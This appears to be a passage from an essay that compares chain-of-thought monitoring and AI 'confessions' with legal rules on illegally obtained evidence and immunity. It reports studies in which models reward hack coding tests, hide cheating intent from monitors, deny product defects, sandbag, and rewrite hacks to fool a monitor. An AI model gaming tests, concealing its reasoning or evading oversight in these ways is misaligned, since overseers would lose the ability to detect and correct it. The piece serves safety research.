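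*Herring* reserved exclusion for deliberate or similarly serious violations, so the officers most at risk of having evidence excluded are also those most likely to know they have something to hide. But many hidden sources are lawful, so abolishing the exclusionary rule would not end parallel construction.

### Penalising what a model writes

A model in training can face a similar incentive, as Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to reward hack, which means it passed the tests without writing working code, for example by making the program exit before the tests could fail. It often stated its plan in its chain of thought, and a monitor that read the chain of thought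 caught 95% of the hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the chain of thought. A little of this training made the model behave somewhat better, but with more, it stopped writing about its intention to cheat and still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor missed most of it. The model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by leaving its intention out of the chain of thought, and only the second preserved the reward for passing the tests.

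That model is long obsolete, but newer work has reproduced the effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small open-weight model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. They chose a version that showed the failure clearly. It hacked 86.3% of the problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks.

They also repeated an experiment by Haskins and colleagues that put no pressure on the reasoning itself. They trained a customer-support model on documents that taught it to hide product defects. Further documents told it that a monitor read its chain of thought and that developers would shut it down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, so the model was like an officer who has heard about the exclusionary rule but has never had evidence excluded under it. The model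 denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

### Reasoning text that developers graded by accident

Developers now generally try to keep the chain of thought away from the program that calculates the reward, but they have not always succeeded. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its reward code could see the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview. These involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

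This was at least the second independent error of its kind, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. An earlier one had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood guesses that somebody who inspected the exact input to the reward code for 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. This is plausible, since a sample of 100 is almost certain to include an affected episode if 8% of episodes are affected (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ is above 99.9%), though the chance is only about 1% if one in 10,000 is affected. Redwood also suggests automatically checking whether the reward changes when only the reasoning in a sample is changed.

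In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI later built a system to detect such grading, ran it on past training, and found that it had made the mistake too. OpenAI estimated that under 3.8% of samples were affected for the most affected GPT-5.4 models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a response to OpenAI's account of the errors, gives the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking as 1.5%.

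OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused.

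The remaining concern is that the grading could suppress rare statements without a visible change in the average. Redwood imagines that a model mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and that the grader marks it down each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would be about 15 episodes in every million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed warnings of this kind at about 3%. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the estimate because a tiny pressure may add up over an enormous training run, and the amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret.

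Keeping a model's reasoning away from the grader removes only the direct incentive to conceal. Redwood notes that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning text, and that a model may learn bad habits from an earlier model's outputs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. It predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

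### Confessions

A developer can reward a model for admitting to a bad intention instead of penalising the intention. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its usual answer and then wrote a separate report on it, called a confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assessed whether it had met each one, and noted any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate judge model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the reward for the answer.

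A model might still try to deceive the second judge, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why honesty could earn more reward. If an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the first judge, the trick earns more on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the second judge, an honest confession earns more as long as that judge can verify it more than 50% of the time. This should be easy, since the model can point to the trick it used, and checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault.

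This argument depends on rewarding the confession separately from the answer. If an honest confession succeeds 90% of the time and a false one 50%, honesty earns an extra 0.4 units of reward on average. If admitting misconduct also reduced the reward for the answer by more than 0.4 units, the model would earn more by denying it. A drug agent has little reason to reveal an unlawful source, because doing so may lose the entire case.

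OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. In one confession, the model said that it had added the numbers and that the sentences did not match them. A judge that counts badly can still check a sentence once the model has pointed out that its length is wrong.

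Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The work, which OpenAI calls a proof of concept, used relatively little computing power and data.

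Barak and colleagues report that after training, confessions got worse on one test, which was for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The prompt warned that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

Confessions may also miss problems that nobody has thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought sometimes reveals them unprompted. Confessions are better at revealing broken rules than hidden influences. When monitors had to detect whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, those that read confessions often did worse than those that read the chain of thought, though the confessions helped in some tests. However, confessions still work when the model has written no chain of thought.

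### Confessions and immunity for testimony

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. In some respects, use immunity is a better comparison. Under *Kastigar*, prosecutors can still use evidence from independent sources against an immunised witness, just as the judge that scores a model's answer can still mark it down for a fault found independently. Federal law also allows prosecutors to charge an immunised witness with perjury, and the confession judge can similarly give a false confession a low score. Both arrangements therefore allow penalties for lying but not for a truthful admission.

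Developers can separate the reward for a confession from the reward for the original answer more cleanly than a prosecutor can separate a witness's interests. A witness deciding whether to testify may worry about reprisals, shame, or prosecution on other evidence. OpenAI applies the confession reward only to the text of the confession, so it does not directly reward a model for cheating in order to have something to admit. The separation is imperfect because the same network writes both the answer and the confession, and training on one could affect the other.

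Use immunity also bars prosecutors from following leads from the testimony, whereas developers want to follow leads from confessions. If a confession reveals a faulty test, developers will repair it. This seems safe, because the repair also removes the loophole for a model that denied using it. Discarding the versions of a model that confess most often would be riskier, because it would favour versions that cheat without confessing. Redwood gives a similar warning about selecting models that show less reward hacking, since the hacking may only have become harder to see.

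Leniency towards those who confess does more harm in court than in training. If judges admitted illegally obtained evidence whenever the officer confessed, a candid officer could search illegally without losing anything. A model that cheats on a training exercise usually harms nobody, but training still strengthens the cheating if the answer keeps its reward. Developers therefore need another way to stop it, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

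### Training for more informative reasoning

Other researchers train models to reveal more in their chain of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a model answer questions with and without a planted clue. A second model, the simulator, read the question, the clue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicted how the first model would answer without the clue. Training favoured reasoning that led to a correct prediction. The reasoning therefore had to credit the clue when, and only when, it affected the answer. The model could keep following clues without penalty, provided that its reasoning showed this.

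When the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to state the clue's influence, and the researchers trained the model on the successful rewrites. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The training raised the monitor's score on clues by 35 points. The score combines how often the monitor detects a clue's influence with how often it correctly finds none. Describing the test to the model, or asking it to reason for longer, helped less.

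The gain was only 2 points in a more general setting, where the simulator had to predict the answer to a related question, such as one about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The two figures come from different measures, and Hase and Potts chose related questions on which the simulator would otherwise have predicted a different answer. Karvonen and colleagues still cite the gap as evidence that success with planted clues may overstate how well a method works generally, and they found broader improvement when they trained models to predict the effects of a wide variety of prompt edits. Hase and Potts's training also taught the model to acknowledge clues supporting an option, but this did not carry over to clues against one.

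Anwar and colleagues do not need to know the clue. For each prompt, their program collects several chains of thought and the answer that followed each one. It then measures how much more likely an answer is after its own chain of thought than after the average one:

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the reasoning).

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The program also divides the reward by the length of the answer and concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A separate penalty applies when the model changes which answers follow from a given text, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

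The researchers applied this training to the model that had learned to hide its coding hacks. For comparison, they rewarded the same model for writing longer reasoning.

| Model | Problems hacked | Problems really solved | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
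| After training for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from reasoning that led to correct code, because the model could already write the code once it had the right plan. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. In the customer-support experiment, the training cut denials of defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained.

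These results show that developers can undo at least some concealment without penalising the model for cheating or telling it what a monitor is looking for. But informative reasoning isn't always faithful. A detailed argument for option D makes D easy to predict, even if the model chose D because of a professor's hint and never mentions the hint. Anwar and colleagues found some signs of greater faithfulness, including a closer match between the plans in the reasoning and the code that followed. They have not yet shown how well the gains persist under further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.

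### What a penalty can safely attach to

Penalizing an act is safest when the evidence doesn't come from the culprit's own account. A hidden test can show that a program doesn't work regardless of what the model wrote about it, just as a recording can show that officers entered a house without a warrant. A model can still learn to fool the test, so it is better for developers to close a loophole than to keep punishing its use.

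Anthropic's tests show that repeated attempts can defeat a monitor. It gave Claude Mythos Preview records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked the model to rewrite them to make the hacks harder to detect. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe warning. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic does not train against this monitor and considers the test with repeated attempts unrealistically hard, but training against the monitor would create similar pressure to evade it.

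Developers can also remove the reward for misbehaving covertly. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as destructive workarounds, Anthropic added training tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding such behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain from doing the same thing less visibly.

Penalizing a stated reason is safe only if the penalty is for falsehood and someone can independently establish the truth. Hase and Potts could check a model's stated reason by removing the clue and running the model again. A perjury prosecutor likewise needs evidence beyond the disputed testimony. Penalizing an honest but unwelcome reason encourages the speaker to offer a more acceptable one. Developers should therefore not lower the reward because a chain of thought admits to a bad motive, even if the motive is a good reason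 to investigate the answer.

This distinction matters more for models because training applies penalties much more effectively than courts do. Orfield's officers learned from occasional hearings, and many other officers never hear what happened to their evidence. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model after each batch of attempts, and every copy of the finished model includes those adjustments. This should deter a clearly identified act better than the exclusionary rule does, but it can also produce concealment much faster.

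An officer who leaves a tip out of a report still remembers it, and a lawyer may find evidence of it in a dispatcher's recording or a deleted group chat. For a model, the chain of thought may be the only readable record of how it reached an answer. If training removes a motive from that text but not its effect on the answer, investigators have only experiments and hard-to-interpret activations to work with. Later models may then learn from the same sanitised text, even if nobody ever graded their own reasoning.
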